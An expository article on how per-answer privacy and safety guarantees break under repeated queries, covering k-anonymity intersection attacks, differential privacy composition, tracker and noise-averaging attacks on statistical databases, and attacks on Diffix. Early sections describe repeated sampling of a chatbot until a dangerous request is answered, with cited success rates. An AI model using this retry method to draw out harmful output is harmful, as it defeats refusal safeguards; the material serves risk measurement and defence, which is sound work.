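# Repeated queries against k-anonymity and against AI systems: when a guarantee about one answer fails over many

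## What a per-query guarantee promises and how repetition can break it

A per-query guarantee applies to each answer, table or other output separately and includes no limit for many of them together. For example, a hospital may check that every table it publishes hides each patient among several others, a database may withhold any count over too few people, and an AI developer may measure how often a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Even if the guarantee holds for every answer, someone who collects enough answers can still learn the secret. *Composition* refers to what remains of a guarantee when someone combines several protected answers. Privacy researchers have studied it in databases for decades, but the question is newer for AI systems, which almost anyone can query thousands of times at little cost.

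*Differential Privacy*, a textbook chapter by Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), gives the hypothetical example of Marcia, a state employee who appears in two published tables. Her employer's table puts her in a group of four people with the same age band and shortened postcode, whose credit scores are 590, 597, 613 and 650. The other table, published by a company that helps people improve their credit, puts her in a group of four with scores of 376, 613, 727 and 815. Either table alone leaves four possible scores for Marcia, but anyone who knows she is in both can tell that hers is 613, the only score the two groups share.

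Suppose a chatbot complies with a certain dangerous request once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, and refuses the rest. A person who makes that request 1,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation, will more likely than not get the answer.

In both cases, a strong promise about one answer becomes a weak one about many, but the mechanisms differ. Marcia's two tables have to be combined, because each contributes something and neither is enough alone. The person who keeps asking the chatbot needs only one compliant answer and gets nothing useful from the refusals. Judging how far the failure of k-anonymity is a guide to AI systems requires keeping these mechanisms distinct.

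### k-anonymity

Deleting names from a table does little to hide the people in it. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and matching it against supposedly anonymous health records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives. Six voters shared the governor's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal district. Ordinary attributes that together can single a person out, such as birth date, sex and postcode, form a *quasi-identifier*, a term Sweeney credits to the statistician Tore Dalenius.

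A release satisfies k-anonymity if each record has the same values for its identifying attributes, called quasi-identifiers, as at least k − 1 other records. The data holder usually achieves this by making values less precise, such as by replacing an exact age with a ten-year band or removing the last digits of a postcode.

The rule limits how well an outsider can match a record to a name. But if all four people in a group have the same disease, an outsider who knows someone is in the group can learn that person's disease without finding the right row. The rule also doesn't account for other published tables. Sweeney's paper defining the rule gives an example of two 2-anonymous versions of one private table. Linking them through the column of medical problems makes some of the patients unique again. Sweeney's remedy was for the data holder to treat every column already published as part of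 the quasi-identifier in later releases, or to build each later release on the earlier one.

That advice works for a single publisher that keeps track of its earlier releases. It doesn't help Marcia, because her employer doesn't know what the credit company sells. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) say that schemes "compose securely" if their guarantees survive independent releases like these, and they use an example of two hospitals to show that k-anonymity does not compose securely.

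### Differential privacy

The main alternative does compose. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a paper from 2006, consider a randomised algorithm M and two neighbouring datasets x and x′, which are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

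Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The inequality means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, at ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is too large to guarantee much. The inequality also limits how much an output can change an observer's beliefs. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Marcia's record was in the data can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% after seeing one output with ε = 1.

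Differential privacy does not stop people from learning about the world. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study which finds that smoking is associated with lung disease. Anyone who knows that Alice smokes will now think she is more likely to be ill, but they would have thought so whether or not she had taken part.

A reader can check whether a table is k-anonymous by looking at it, but not whether it is differentially private, because the inequality that defines differential privacy concerns the algorithm and all the outputs it might have produced. Dwork and colleagues therefore call k-anonymity a "syntactic" notion, since it describes the form of the output. The more abstract definition of differential privacy makes it possible to derive a guarantee for many answers together. Steinke (2022) proves in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that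 in the simplest case the epsilons add up, so ten independent analyses at ε = 0.1 are together differentially private at ε = 1.

The definition of "record" sets the *unit of protection*, which is what the guarantee covers. It may be one row, one text sequence, one conversation or one person. Suppose each record is a conversation, ε is 0.1, and somebody has had fifty conversations. The bound for that person is then ε = 5, a factor of about 148, compared with 1.11 for a single conversation. k-anonymity has the same problem. Sweeney assumes that no two rows belong to the same person, and without that assumption a patient with three visits could account for three of the four rows in a group.

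### Three ways repetition hurts

**Combining different answers.** An attacker can combine different answers about the same person, as happens to Marcia. In an *intersection attack*, the attacker finds a person's group in several releases and keeps only the secret values that appear in all of them. Ganta and colleagues treat this as a simple kind of composition attack. Another kind is *differencing*, where the attacker subtracts one permitted answer from another. In Steinke's example, an employer sees only how many staff are receiving cancer treatment, and notices that the number went up on the day a particular person joined. These attacks need answers that differ, so a second copy of the same table doesn't help the attacker.

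**Retrying until one answer discloses everything** can work even if the answers are unrelated. The attacker discards every failure and stops at the first success, as with the chatbot.

Repeating a query can average away the noise that protects the answer. Suppose a database adds fresh, unbiased random noise with a standard deviation of 14 to each count it reports. If the true count is 3, one answer reveals little about it. The average of n answers has a standard deviation of 14/√n, so after 10,000 repetitions it is 0.14, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost certainly gives 3. Noise of this size can make each answer differentially private at ε = 0.1. Differential privacy does not prevent the averaging, but it does bound the total privacy loss. By Steinke's sum, the total ε for 10,000 answers is 1,000, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

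Only combining different answers can be an intersection attack. *Repeated sampling*, which means drawing many outputs from a model for the same or nearly the same prompt, can serve either of the other two purposes. The attacker may be waiting for one lucky output, or may be counting how often each answer appears. If a model names the right home town for somebody in 4% of its answers and each wrong town in less than 1%, no single answer is reliable, but a few hundred samples will usually pick out the right town.

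The defences differ too. A system that stores its first answer and returns it whenever the same question is repeated stops both retrying and averaging, until the attacker rewords the question. It doesn't protect Marcia, because her two tables already answer different questions.

### How fast retrying succeeds

Let p be the probability that one attempt yields a bad answer. The chance that an attempt fails to do so is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one bad answer is

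1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. It is 9.5% for 100 attempts, about 50% for 693, and 95% for 3,000.

Assuming independence is reasonable when somebody sends one fixed prompt to one fixed model in separate conversations with random sampling. The assumption fails if the system remembers earlier attempts, or if p is an average over many prompts. For example, if one prompt in a thousand always works and the rest never do, the average is still 0.1%, but a person who picks a prompt at random and repeats it a thousand times has a 0.1% chance of success, the same as with one attempt.

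Even when events are not independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the probability of at least one success in n attempts is at most np. When np is small, this bound is close to the formula for independent attempts (10% against 9.5% at a hundred attempts). At a thousand attempts np is 1, and the bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Since np is also the average number of successes, it is easy to confuse that average with the probability of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. This is correct, but in a footnote they also equate the average with the probability of seeing at least one harmful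 output, which is again about 63%.

Small values of p matter in practice. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several open models without trying to trick them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most predictable reply to each. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

Probabilities this low are hard to detect by testing. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure estimates near zero when testers sample each prompt only a few times, and higher, more stable estimates after more samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard confidence interval to the chance of harm from one fixed prompt. By its formula, even after a thousand samples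 with no harmful output, p could still be as high as 0.53% at 99% confidence, five times the rate in the chatbot example. The lower end of the interval is zero, which is equally uninformative. The paper's own method searches for harmful continuations and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them, which gives a lower bound on p.

### Four things a guarantee can bound

Guarantees also differ in what they limit, and this largely settles how they behave under repetition.

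Some guarantees limit *the form of each answer*. k-anonymity does this, and so does a *minimum group size*, the rule that suppresses any result based on fewer than a set number of people or records. Query databases have long used such rules, and some published statistics on AI conversations now rely on them. These rules are easy to check and explain, but they provide no quantity that can be added up over many answers, so they set no bound, even a loose one, on the risk from all the answers together. Whether the collection of answers is safe depends on what they contain.

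Other guarantees limit the probability of a bad answer. Some are measured, such as a refusal rate, and others are proved. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) adapt work on preventing copyright violations to prove that, for each forbidden output on a list, no prompt can make the system produce that output with probability above a stated limit. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can shift the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on one wording may be a poor guide to the rate on another. Because the proved limit covers all prompts, the np bound still holds when an attacker rewords the request.

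Emde and colleagues calculate the limit for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one such failure a year. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the limit has to be around 10⁻⁹ (more precisely, about 3 × 10⁻⁹). However, their limit applies to each listed output separately. If a forbidden answer has a million wordings, each with a chance of one in a billion, the chance of getting some version of it may be as high as one in a thousand. Repetition also occurs inside their system, which may draw up to T candidate answers before giving up, so the bound includes T as a multiplier.

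A third possibility is to limit *the information in each answer*. *Leakage* is how much an answer changes what the asker can infer about a protected fact, and researchers often measure it in bits. Two answers together can leak more than the sum of what each leaks alone. Suppose the secret is a yes or a no, one answer is the result of a fair coin toss, and the other is whether the toss matches the secret. Each answer alone leaks nothing, but together they reveal the secret. A limit on leakage therefore composes only if it holds given everything the asker has already seen, and the answer to a harmless-looking question about a dangerous subject may reveal more to someone who has seen earlier answers. Averages can also mislead, because an answer that leaks a tenth of a bit on average may reveal an entire ten-bit secret one time in a hundred. The risk then grows with each retry.

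Finally, a guarantee can limit *the process that produced the model*. If a developer trains a model with a differentially private algorithm, the trained model is the protected output, and the developer counts the ε only once. Anything users later do with the model is *post-processing*, meaning use of an output without touching the data again, and Fioretto and colleagues list immunity to post-processing among the basic properties of differential privacy. A million questions then reveal no more about a training record than the ε already allowed. Of the four guarantees, only this one can hold no matter how many questions users ask. But it protects only the records in the training data, at whatever unit the developer chose, and does not affect whether the model will explain how to build a bomb on the thousandth request.

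## Two hospitals publish k-anonymous tables

Marcia's two tables are a small example of an attack that Ganta and colleagues illustrate with hospital records and then test on census data. In their example, two hospitals in the same city publish anonymised discharge records without consulting each other. Each shortens its patients' postcodes and replaces their ages with ranges, which makes the first hospital's table 4-anonymous and the second's 6-anonymous. Both leave medical conditions unchanged.

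Alice is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. Her employer knows all this and wants to find out what is wrong with her. Each table contains only one group that she could be in:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's group | Under 30, postcode starting 130 | Under 35, postcode starting 130 |
| Records in the group | 4 | 6 |
| Conditions | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two records) | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two records), cancer (two records) |
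| Different conditions | 3 | 4 |

The employer can infer that Alice has AIDS without being able to tell which record is hers in either table, because AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups.

### How the attack works

The same intersection attack works on any number of releases. In each release, the attacker finds the group whose ranges cover a person's age, postcode and other identifying attributes. The attacker lists each sensitive value in that group once, however many records have it, and then keeps only the values that appear in every list.

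Ganta and colleagues define a person's *effective anonymity* in a release as the number of different sensitive values in that person's group. For Alice it is 3 in the first table, where k is 4, and 4 in the second, where k is 6. Intersecting the two tables reduces it to 1. Effective anonymity is lower than k when values repeat within a group, sometimes much lower. In the first hospital's table, all four patients in their thirties have cancer, so their effective anonymity is 1 even without the second table.

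If c values remain possible after the attack, the attacker's confidence is 1/c, which is 100% for one value and 25% for four. This treats the remaining values as equally likely. A more careful attacker would also look at how many records have each value, so 1/c can understate the risk.

### What the attacker needs

The attack requires tables that contain exact sensitive values. K-anonymous tables normally do, because k-anonymity blurs only the identifying attributes so that researchers can see the true distribution of diseases or incomes.

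The attacker must also be able to find a person's group, which Ganta and colleagues call *locatability*. Some anonymisation methods always allow this, such as Mondrian, which repeatedly splits the population by attributes such as age and publishes the resulting ranges. Microaggregation makes the search harder because it publishes the group's average for each attribute instead of ranges. Even so, picking the group with the nearest average found the right one for about 70% of people in census data.

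The attack works only if the person is in both tables and the attacker knows it. Bu, Fu and colleagues (2008), in *Privacy Preserving Serial Data Publishing By Role Composition*, object that learning that someone visited both hospitals can be as hard as learning the secret itself, since hospital visits are confidential too. They find it more plausible that an attacker knows about the visits of a few close friends. An employer who sees sick notes might have similar knowledge.

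Finally, the secret must be the same in both tables. Suppose Alice had gone to the first hospital with heart disease and to the second with flu. Her two groups could look as they do above, and her employer would wrongly conclude that she had AIDS.

### Results on census records

Ganta and colleagues ran the attack on two public databases of census records, Adult (30,162 people) and IPUMS (70,187). The secret was each person's occupation, and the identifying attributes included age, education, marital status and race. They drew two random samples from each database, with 5,000 people in both samples, anonymised the samples separately, and tried to infer the occupations of those 5,000.

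With k = 5 in both samples, the attack left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the shared people in Adult (roughly 600) and about 60% in IPUMS (roughly 3,000). It left four or fewer, which means at least 25% confidence, for more than 60% in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. By the same measure, someone without the tables would have 7% confidence in Adult, which has 14 occupations, and 0.4% in IPUMS, which has 247.

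These figures are for an attacker who always finds the right group and knows who is in both samples. They also include anyone whose group had only one occupation to begin with. But average effective anonymity was much lower after the intersection than before it, so the second release clearly caused much of the loss of privacy.

The groups were not especially small either. In IPUMS, the average group at k = 5 had close to 40 people, because the method could merge values only along fixed categories and often made groups larger than the minimum.

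IPUMS probably did worse than Adult because it has 247 occupations rather than 14. Suppose a person's group in each release contains ten different occupations, including their own. With 14 occupations in total, the two lists must share at least six. With 247, if the other nine on each list are random, there is about a 71% chance that the lists share only the true occupation.

Real occupations are not equally common, so the number of categories is only a rough guide. When Ganta and colleagues made industry the secret in IPUMS instead of occupation, the average drop in effective anonymity was larger, even though there are only 145 industries. The drop increased with *entropy*, which is higher when people are spread more evenly over more categories. Entropy was 4.30 for occupation, 4.35 for industry and 5.56 for income.

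They also tried two, three and four releases covering the same 5,000 people in IPUMS. At small k, extra releases fully exposed considerably more people. At larger k they added little, because the groups were too big for another release to narrow the list much. This is encouraging for a publisher who can use large groups, but it comes from one database and at most four releases, so it doesn't limit what a fifth could reveal.

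### Why diverse groups can share a single value

An obvious response to a group in which everyone has cancer is to require variety. *l-diversity* requires every group to have at least l "well-represented" sensitive values. In the simplest version this just means l different values. The version in the experiments uses entropy. If p(s) is the fraction of a group's records with the value s, the group must satisfy

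−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l.

A group with exactly l distinct values just meets this requirement if the values are equally common, and otherwise falls short. Alice's groups score about 2.8 and 3.8, so both pass for l = 2. *t-closeness* instead requires the distance between each group's distribution of sensitive values and the whole table's distribution to be at most t.

Ganta and colleagues found that both rules protected better than plain k-anonymity but still allowed considerable exposure. The rules also made the groups much larger. In IPUMS with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity alone, about 450 with l = 5 added, and close to 1,300 with t = 0.4. Larger groups require vaguer ages and birthplaces, which makes the data less useful to researchers.

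The trouble with l-diversity is that it controls how many values each group has, but not which ones. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *(ℓ, δ)-Diversity*, work out the worst case. Let N be the number of possible sensitive values. A group with l different values rules out the other N − l. If somebody's groups in r releases all rule out different values, they rule out r(N − l) between them, which leaves

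N − r(N − l)

possibilities, or only the true value if the formula gives less than one. With the 247 occupations in IPUMS, Alice's groups in two releases could each contain 124 occupations and have only hers in common. With three releases, each group could contain 165.

An overlap this small is unlikely, since two random lists of 124 occupations would typically share about 60. But l-diversity does not rule it out, so even l = 124 guarantees nothing about two releases together.

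t-closeness does restrict which values a group contains. At t = 0, every group would have the same mix as the whole table, and finding Alice's group would tell her employer nothing that the full table didn't. But researchers couldn't use such a table to learn how disease varies with age or postcode, which is often the reason for publishing it.

Rameshwar and Tandon propose a weaker rule, (l, δ)-diversity, which requires a table to be l-diverse only with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that this property still roughly holds when an attacker links several tables. However, the proof assumes that the records are independent draws from the same distribution, which is doubtful for two hospitals that specialise in different illnesses.

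### Coordinating the releases

Ganta and colleagues write that the schemes they attacked were not designed for independent releases, and that they don't regard their results as exposing a flaw. That is fair to the designers, but publishers still face the risk, because they can't recall a public table or stop someone else from publishing another one later.

A publisher that controls all the releases can do better. Xiao and Tao's *m-Invariance* (2007) considers a hospital that publishes the past six months' diagnoses every quarter. A patient, Bob, is in two successive releases. His group has dyspepsia and bronchitis in the first, and dyspepsia and gastritis in the second, so he must have dyspepsia. Grouping patients differently in the second release would not have protected him, because nobody in the hospital's data had bronchitis by then, which was enough to rule it out.

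Their rule, *m-invariance*, requires every group to have at least m records, all with different sensitive values. A person's groups in successive releases must also have the same set of values, so that intersecting them rules out none of those values. If the data no longer contain a value that a group must have, the publisher adds a counterfeit record, such as an invented bronchitis patient in Bob's group. The publisher also releases the number of counterfeits in each group so that researchers can correct for them. Xiao and Tao prove that, under their assumptions, the attacker's chance of working out a person's value is at most 1/m.

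The tests of m-invariance used a table of 200,000 census records and repeatedly replaced some of them until 600,000 had appeared. l-diversity with l = 2 left nearly 100,000 of these records completely exposed. m-invariance with m = 10 needed only a few counterfeit records, at most 12 in any release.

The proof assumes that a person's recorded condition stays the same from one release to the next. Bu and colleagues show what can go wrong when some conditions change and others are permanent. In their example a hospital publishes three releases about six patients, two of whom have HIV. Every release divides the patients into two groups of three, and every group has one case each of HIV, flu and fever, which satisfies 3-invariance:

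- In the first release, the groups are patients 1, 2, 3 and patients 4, 5, 6.
- In the second, they are 2, 3, 6 and 1, 4, 5.
- In the third, they are 2, 3, 5 and 1, 4, 6.

HIV is permanent, so the same two patients have it throughout, and they are never in the same group. If patient 1 had HIV, the first release would rule out patients 2 and 3 as the other carrier, the second would rule out 4 and 5, and the third would rule out 6. Nobody would be left, so patient 1 does not have HIV. The same reasoning rules out patient 6. Patients 1, 4 and 6 form a group in the third release, so one of them has HIV, and it must be patient 4. The attacker learns this by comparing who was grouped with whom. Intersecting the lists of conditions would reveal nothing, because all the lists are identical.

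m-invariance also requires the publisher to know what came before. The second hospital could give Alice the same list of conditions as the first only if it knew which group she was in there.

In *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, Clifton and Tassa suggest that the hospitals publish one joint table instead. Cryptographic protocols would let them compute it together, and researchers would benefit from the larger dataset. A joint table would protect Alice from her employer, but this approach works only for organisations that know about each other and are willing to cooperate. And when the hospitals want to update their table, they face the same problem as Bob's hospital.

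Clifton and Tassa's case for k-anonymity and its relatives is stronger when there is only one release. A hospital often can't predict what researchers will want to ask, so it has good reason to publish a table rather than answer queries. Researchers can then run as many analyses as they like without extracting anything that wasn't already in the table, whereas a database that answers queries has to be protected against differencing. Adding noise can also make answers useless. Clifton and Tassa cite a differentially private query for the mean income of a US county, which at ε = 1 came within $10,000 of the true figure of $16,708 only 12% of the time. These are serious advantages, but they don't make a second release safer.

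More recent defenders of k-anonymity accept this. In *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) say that merging two k-anonymous tables preserves k-anonymity if the tables cover different people, but may quickly leave people unprotected if some appear in both. They conclude that k-anonymity is unsuitable for successive releases about the same people.

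Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also favour a newer version, *probabilistic k-anonymity*, in which an intruder's chance of correctly linking a person to a record is at most 1/k, whatever non-anonymous data the intruder has. The other hospital's table is anonymised, so this definition doesn't cover Alice's case either. They criticise differential privacy too, because in practice the epsilons of successive releases have added up to two- or even three-digit totals. But they acknowledge that no other model handles successive releases better.

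### Sampling before anonymising

*On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (Li, Qardaji and Su, 2011) shows how to give k-anonymisation a guarantee that still holds, though more weakly, over several releases. The publisher has to take a random sample first, then choose the groups in a way that doesn't depend too much on any one person's data.

Most k-anonymisation methods fail the requirement about groups. Suppose only one person in a town is worth more than $10 million, and a 20-anonymous table has a group whose net worth ranges from $900,000 to $35 million. Anyone can infer that the rich resident is in the data and is worth $35 million, even though 19 other records look the same. Li and colleagues call a method *strongly safe* if it sets all the ranges independently of the data and then deletes any group with fewer than k records. Fixed ranges can fit the data badly, so they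 also allow the publisher to choose ranges from the data with a differentially private algorithm.

Sampling creates doubt about who is in each table. If each hospital independently includes each patient's record with probability 20%, Alice is in both tables only 4% of the time. Her employer can still find the group she would belong to in each table and look for a condition the two groups share, but that condition may well belong to other people.

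Together, the two steps satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a looser form of differential privacy that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the usual inequality. The extra term allows for a small probability that the ordinary bound fails. To find δ for a strongly safe method with sampling probability β, Li and colleagues define γ = 1 − (1 − β)/e^ε. For n people whose records look the same after anonymisation, they calculate the chance that the sample includes more than a fraction γ of them. They set δ to the largest such chance over all n of at least k/γ − 1.

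For a 20% sample and ε = 1, γ is about 0.71, so δ is the chance that the sample includes more than 71% of the matching people. This is much less likely in a large group than in a small one. δ is about six in a billion for k = 20, but about 0.5% for k = 5, the value in the census experiment. A 0.5% chance of failure is far too high for a table of several thousand people.

This does help Alice. If both hospitals sample independently with k = 20 and ε = 1, the two tables together satisfy the definition with ε = 2 and a δ of about twelve in a billion, even if neither hospital knows that the other exists.

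However, the guarantee relies on outsiders not knowing what is in the sample, and any further answer about the same sample can reveal that. Li and colleagues give an example with two outputs. The first states whether men outnumber women in the sample, but reverses the answer if a particular person is in it. The second gives the percentage of men, with enough noise to be differentially private. Either output is acceptable alone, but an attacker who has both can usually tell from the percentage whether the first answer was reversed, and so whether that person is in the sample. The publisher therefore has to draw a fresh sample for each release and use it for nothing else.

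To show that fresh sampling can support many releases, Li and colleagues give an example of fifty, each from a new 20% sample and each with ε = 0.02, for a total ε of 1. But their theorem covers k-anonymisation only when ε is at least −ln(1 − β), which is 0.22 for a 20% sample, so fifty k-anonymous releases would have a total ε of more than 11. To reach 0.02 per release, a hospital would have to sample only about 2% of its patients each time and use larger groups to keep δ small.

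## A database that refuses questions about small groups

A hospital can keep its records private and answer researchers' questions about them instead of publishing tables. Researchers then see only counts, totals and averages, and have no rows to match against names. The usual safeguard is to set a minimum group size k and refuse any question that fewer than k records match.

Suppose a company's health database has a minimum group size of ten. It reports that 12 employees have diabetes, and that 11 employees outside the Oslo office have diabetes. Both groups are large enough, but anyone who knows that Ingrid is the only person in the Oslo office can subtract 11 from 12 and learn that she has diabetes. If both answers had been 12, the subtraction would have shown that she doesn't.

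This attack is called differencing, and raising the minimum group size to 100 doesn't stop it. The attacker can add the same irrelevant people to both groups, such as everyone in a large sales department, and they cancel out in the subtraction.

### Building a forbidden question from permitted ones

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how general the problem is. Its example is an invented database of 12 university employees, in which Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. If the system refuses only questions about small groups, an attacker who knows this about Dodd can ask for the total salary of all 12 employees ($194,000), then the total for everyone except female computer science professors ($179,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

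The natural fix is to refuse questions about nearly everybody as well. With n records, the system then answers only if between k and n − k of them match. With 12 employees and k = 2, it answers only if between 2 and 10 match, which blocks both of those questions.

The rule doesn't protect Dodd. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so the difference is again Dodd's salary of $15,000. Denning and her co-authors call the description "women who are not computer science professors" an *individual tracker*, an idea they credit to Jan Schlörer. This tracker works only for Dodd, so an attacker needs a new one for each target.

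A *general tracker* works for everyone in the database. It is any description T that matches between 2k and n − 2k records. Let C be the group that the system refuses to discuss because it is too small, and let q be a count or a total. Then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone).

People in C match both of the first two descriptions, and everyone else matches exactly one. Adding the two answers therefore counts the people in C twice and everyone else once, and subtracting the figure for everyone leaves C. In the university database, the seven men can serve as T:

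| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men, plus female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, who already include Dodd | 5 | $90,000 |
| Everyone | 12 | $194,000 |

Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives one person with a salary of $15,000. The system won't answer a question about all 12 people, but the attacker can calculate that row by adding the figures for men and women.

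General trackers are easy to find. In a database of a million people with a minimum group size, k, of 100, any description that matches between 200 and 999,800 people works as one, so sex alone is enough. Ruling out general trackers requires k to exceed a quarter of the database, and the system must then refuse queries for more than half of all possible group sizes. Even then, Denning and colleagues found that a pair of trackers used together can work until k exceeds a third of the database. They concluded that severe limits would ruin a database as a source of statistics without securing its records.

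In 1980 Denning wrote that in all such attacks the user controls which records go into each answer. That control also makes a query database useful to researchers.

### Adding noise, and keeping it the same

Trackers depend on exact answers. If the system adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each count, the noise in the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about 7, which easily hides one person. But averaging 10,000 repeats of each question cuts the noise in each count to 0.05, and subtracting the counts works again.

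Adding the same noise to the answer each time a question is repeated prevents this only until the attacker rewords the question. In a database that records ages in whole years, "over 17" and "at least 18" match the same people, but a system that generates noise from the wording will treat them as different questions.

The commercial system Diffix tried to defend against both repetition and differencing. Its makers offered unlimited queries with little noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), the designers' description of one version, explains that each condition in a question adds two kinds of noise to the answer. *Static* noise depends only on the condition, so "age = 37" adds the same static noise to every question that contains it. This defends against averaging. *Dynamic* noise depends on the condition and on exactly which people match the whole question. It defends against differencing, because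 two groups that differ by one person get different noise. Diffix also suppresses small counts, using a threshold that varies randomly around four so that attackers can't rely on a fixed cut-off.

The dynamic noise was a weakness. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode and wants to know whether Bob has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode do not have HIV, asks again with the added condition "age is not 37", and subtracts the second answer from the first.

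The static noise for the shared conditions cancels. What happens to the dynamic noise depends on Bob:

- If Bob has HIV, neither question counts him. Both match exactly the same people, so the dynamic noise for the shared conditions cancels too. Only the noise for "age is not 37" remains, with a variance of 2.
- If Bob does not have HIV, the groups differ by one person and none of the dynamic noise cancels. If the attacker uses m known attributes, the variance is 2m + 2, or 12 for five attributes.

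The attacker can therefore learn about Bob from how noisy the difference is, even when the noise hides the count. When the attacker uses more attributes, Diffix adds more noise, which makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

The attacker cannot estimate a variance from one difference, and repeating the same pair of questions would return the same noise. So the attacker adds conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age at least 15" in a question that already specifies "age = 23". Each dummy condition adds new noise. If Bob has HIV, the new noise cancels in every subtraction and the differences stay the same, apart from rounding. Otherwise, the differences vary from one pair of questions to the next.

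Gadotti and colleagues programmed Diffix's counting mechanism from its published description and tested this attack on four datasets. The attack correctly inferred between 87% and 97% of people's yes-or-no secrets, with a median of 304 queries per person. It did just as well when they replaced the secrets in one census dataset with random values, so its accuracy didn't come from correlations such as the one between education and income. The attacker needed to know a lot about each target, ten attributes in that dataset and forty in another, but in a dataset of credit applications, six attributes were enough to get 93% of the secrets right.

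Diffix's designers had objected that an earlier version of the attack relied on assumptions that rarely held in the data they had examined. The later version largely meets this objection by using extra queries to check whether its assumptions hold for a particular person. Removing dummy conditions automatically isn't a simple fix either, because detecting them can be slow, and if the system always drops "age is not 15", the attacker learns that nobody in the database is 15.

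### Reconstructing the whole database

Better-designed noise can stop an attack like this one. But in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if the noise is small enough, the answers to enough questions determine most of a database, however the system chooses the noise.

The setting is a database of n people, each with one secret yes-or-no value. The attacker knows everything else about them and can ask how many people in a chosen group have the value "yes". Every answer is wrong by at most E.

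Suppose first that the attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of guessed secrets that fits all the answers to within E. Any such list has at most 4E mistakes. To see why, suppose the list marks "no" for more than 2E people whose true value is "yes". One of the questions was about exactly those people. Their true count is more than 2E and their guessed count is zero, so no answer can be within E of both. The list can therefore wrongly mark at most 2E people "no" and, by the same argument, at most 2E people "yes". *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of errors of up to 5% of n, which still let the attacker recover 80% of the secrets.

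Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ questions, which is infeasible even for a hundred people. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, provided the errors are well below √n. The attacker lets each secret be any number between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard optimisation method) to find values that fit the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1.

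The threshold √n is 100 people in a database of 10,000 and 1,000 in a database of a million. √n gives the threshold's rate of growth, and the exact cut-off also depends on a constant multiplier. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe a later attack that uses 2n specially chosen questions and recovers at least 90% of the secrets if every error is below √n/13. For 10,000 people, that means 20,000 questions with errors of up to seven people each.

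Larger errors do not guarantee privacy. A system could compute every answer from the same random half of its records and scale up the results. The errors would typically be around √n, and nobody could reconstruct the records left out, but the answers might reveal everything about the people in the sample.

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, carried out a reconstruction attack on Diffix during a competition in which its vendor, Aircloak, paid for successful attacks. They wanted to know which loans in a Czech bank's data had a particular status. They needed to ask about random groups of clients, but listing the clients one by one would have added many conditions to each query, and therefore much more noise. Instead, they did arithmetic on the client numbers and selected clients by one digit of the result.

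They asked 3,500 questions about a range of client numbers containing 73 loans, and the answers had noise of standard deviation 4. The attack got every loan right, both in this range and in ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

This noise is well above √n/13, which is less than 1 for groups this small. The attack can still work, because √n/13 is a level at which it is certain to succeed even against the worst possible errors. Random errors are easier to overcome because they partly cancel over many questions. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050.

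Aircloak responded by restricting the questions users could ask. A later redesign, *Diffix Elm* (2022), goes further and no longer lets users specify which people an answer includes. This addresses the feature Denning identified in 1980, but makes the system less useful to researchers who want to define their own groups.

### Checking the history of questions

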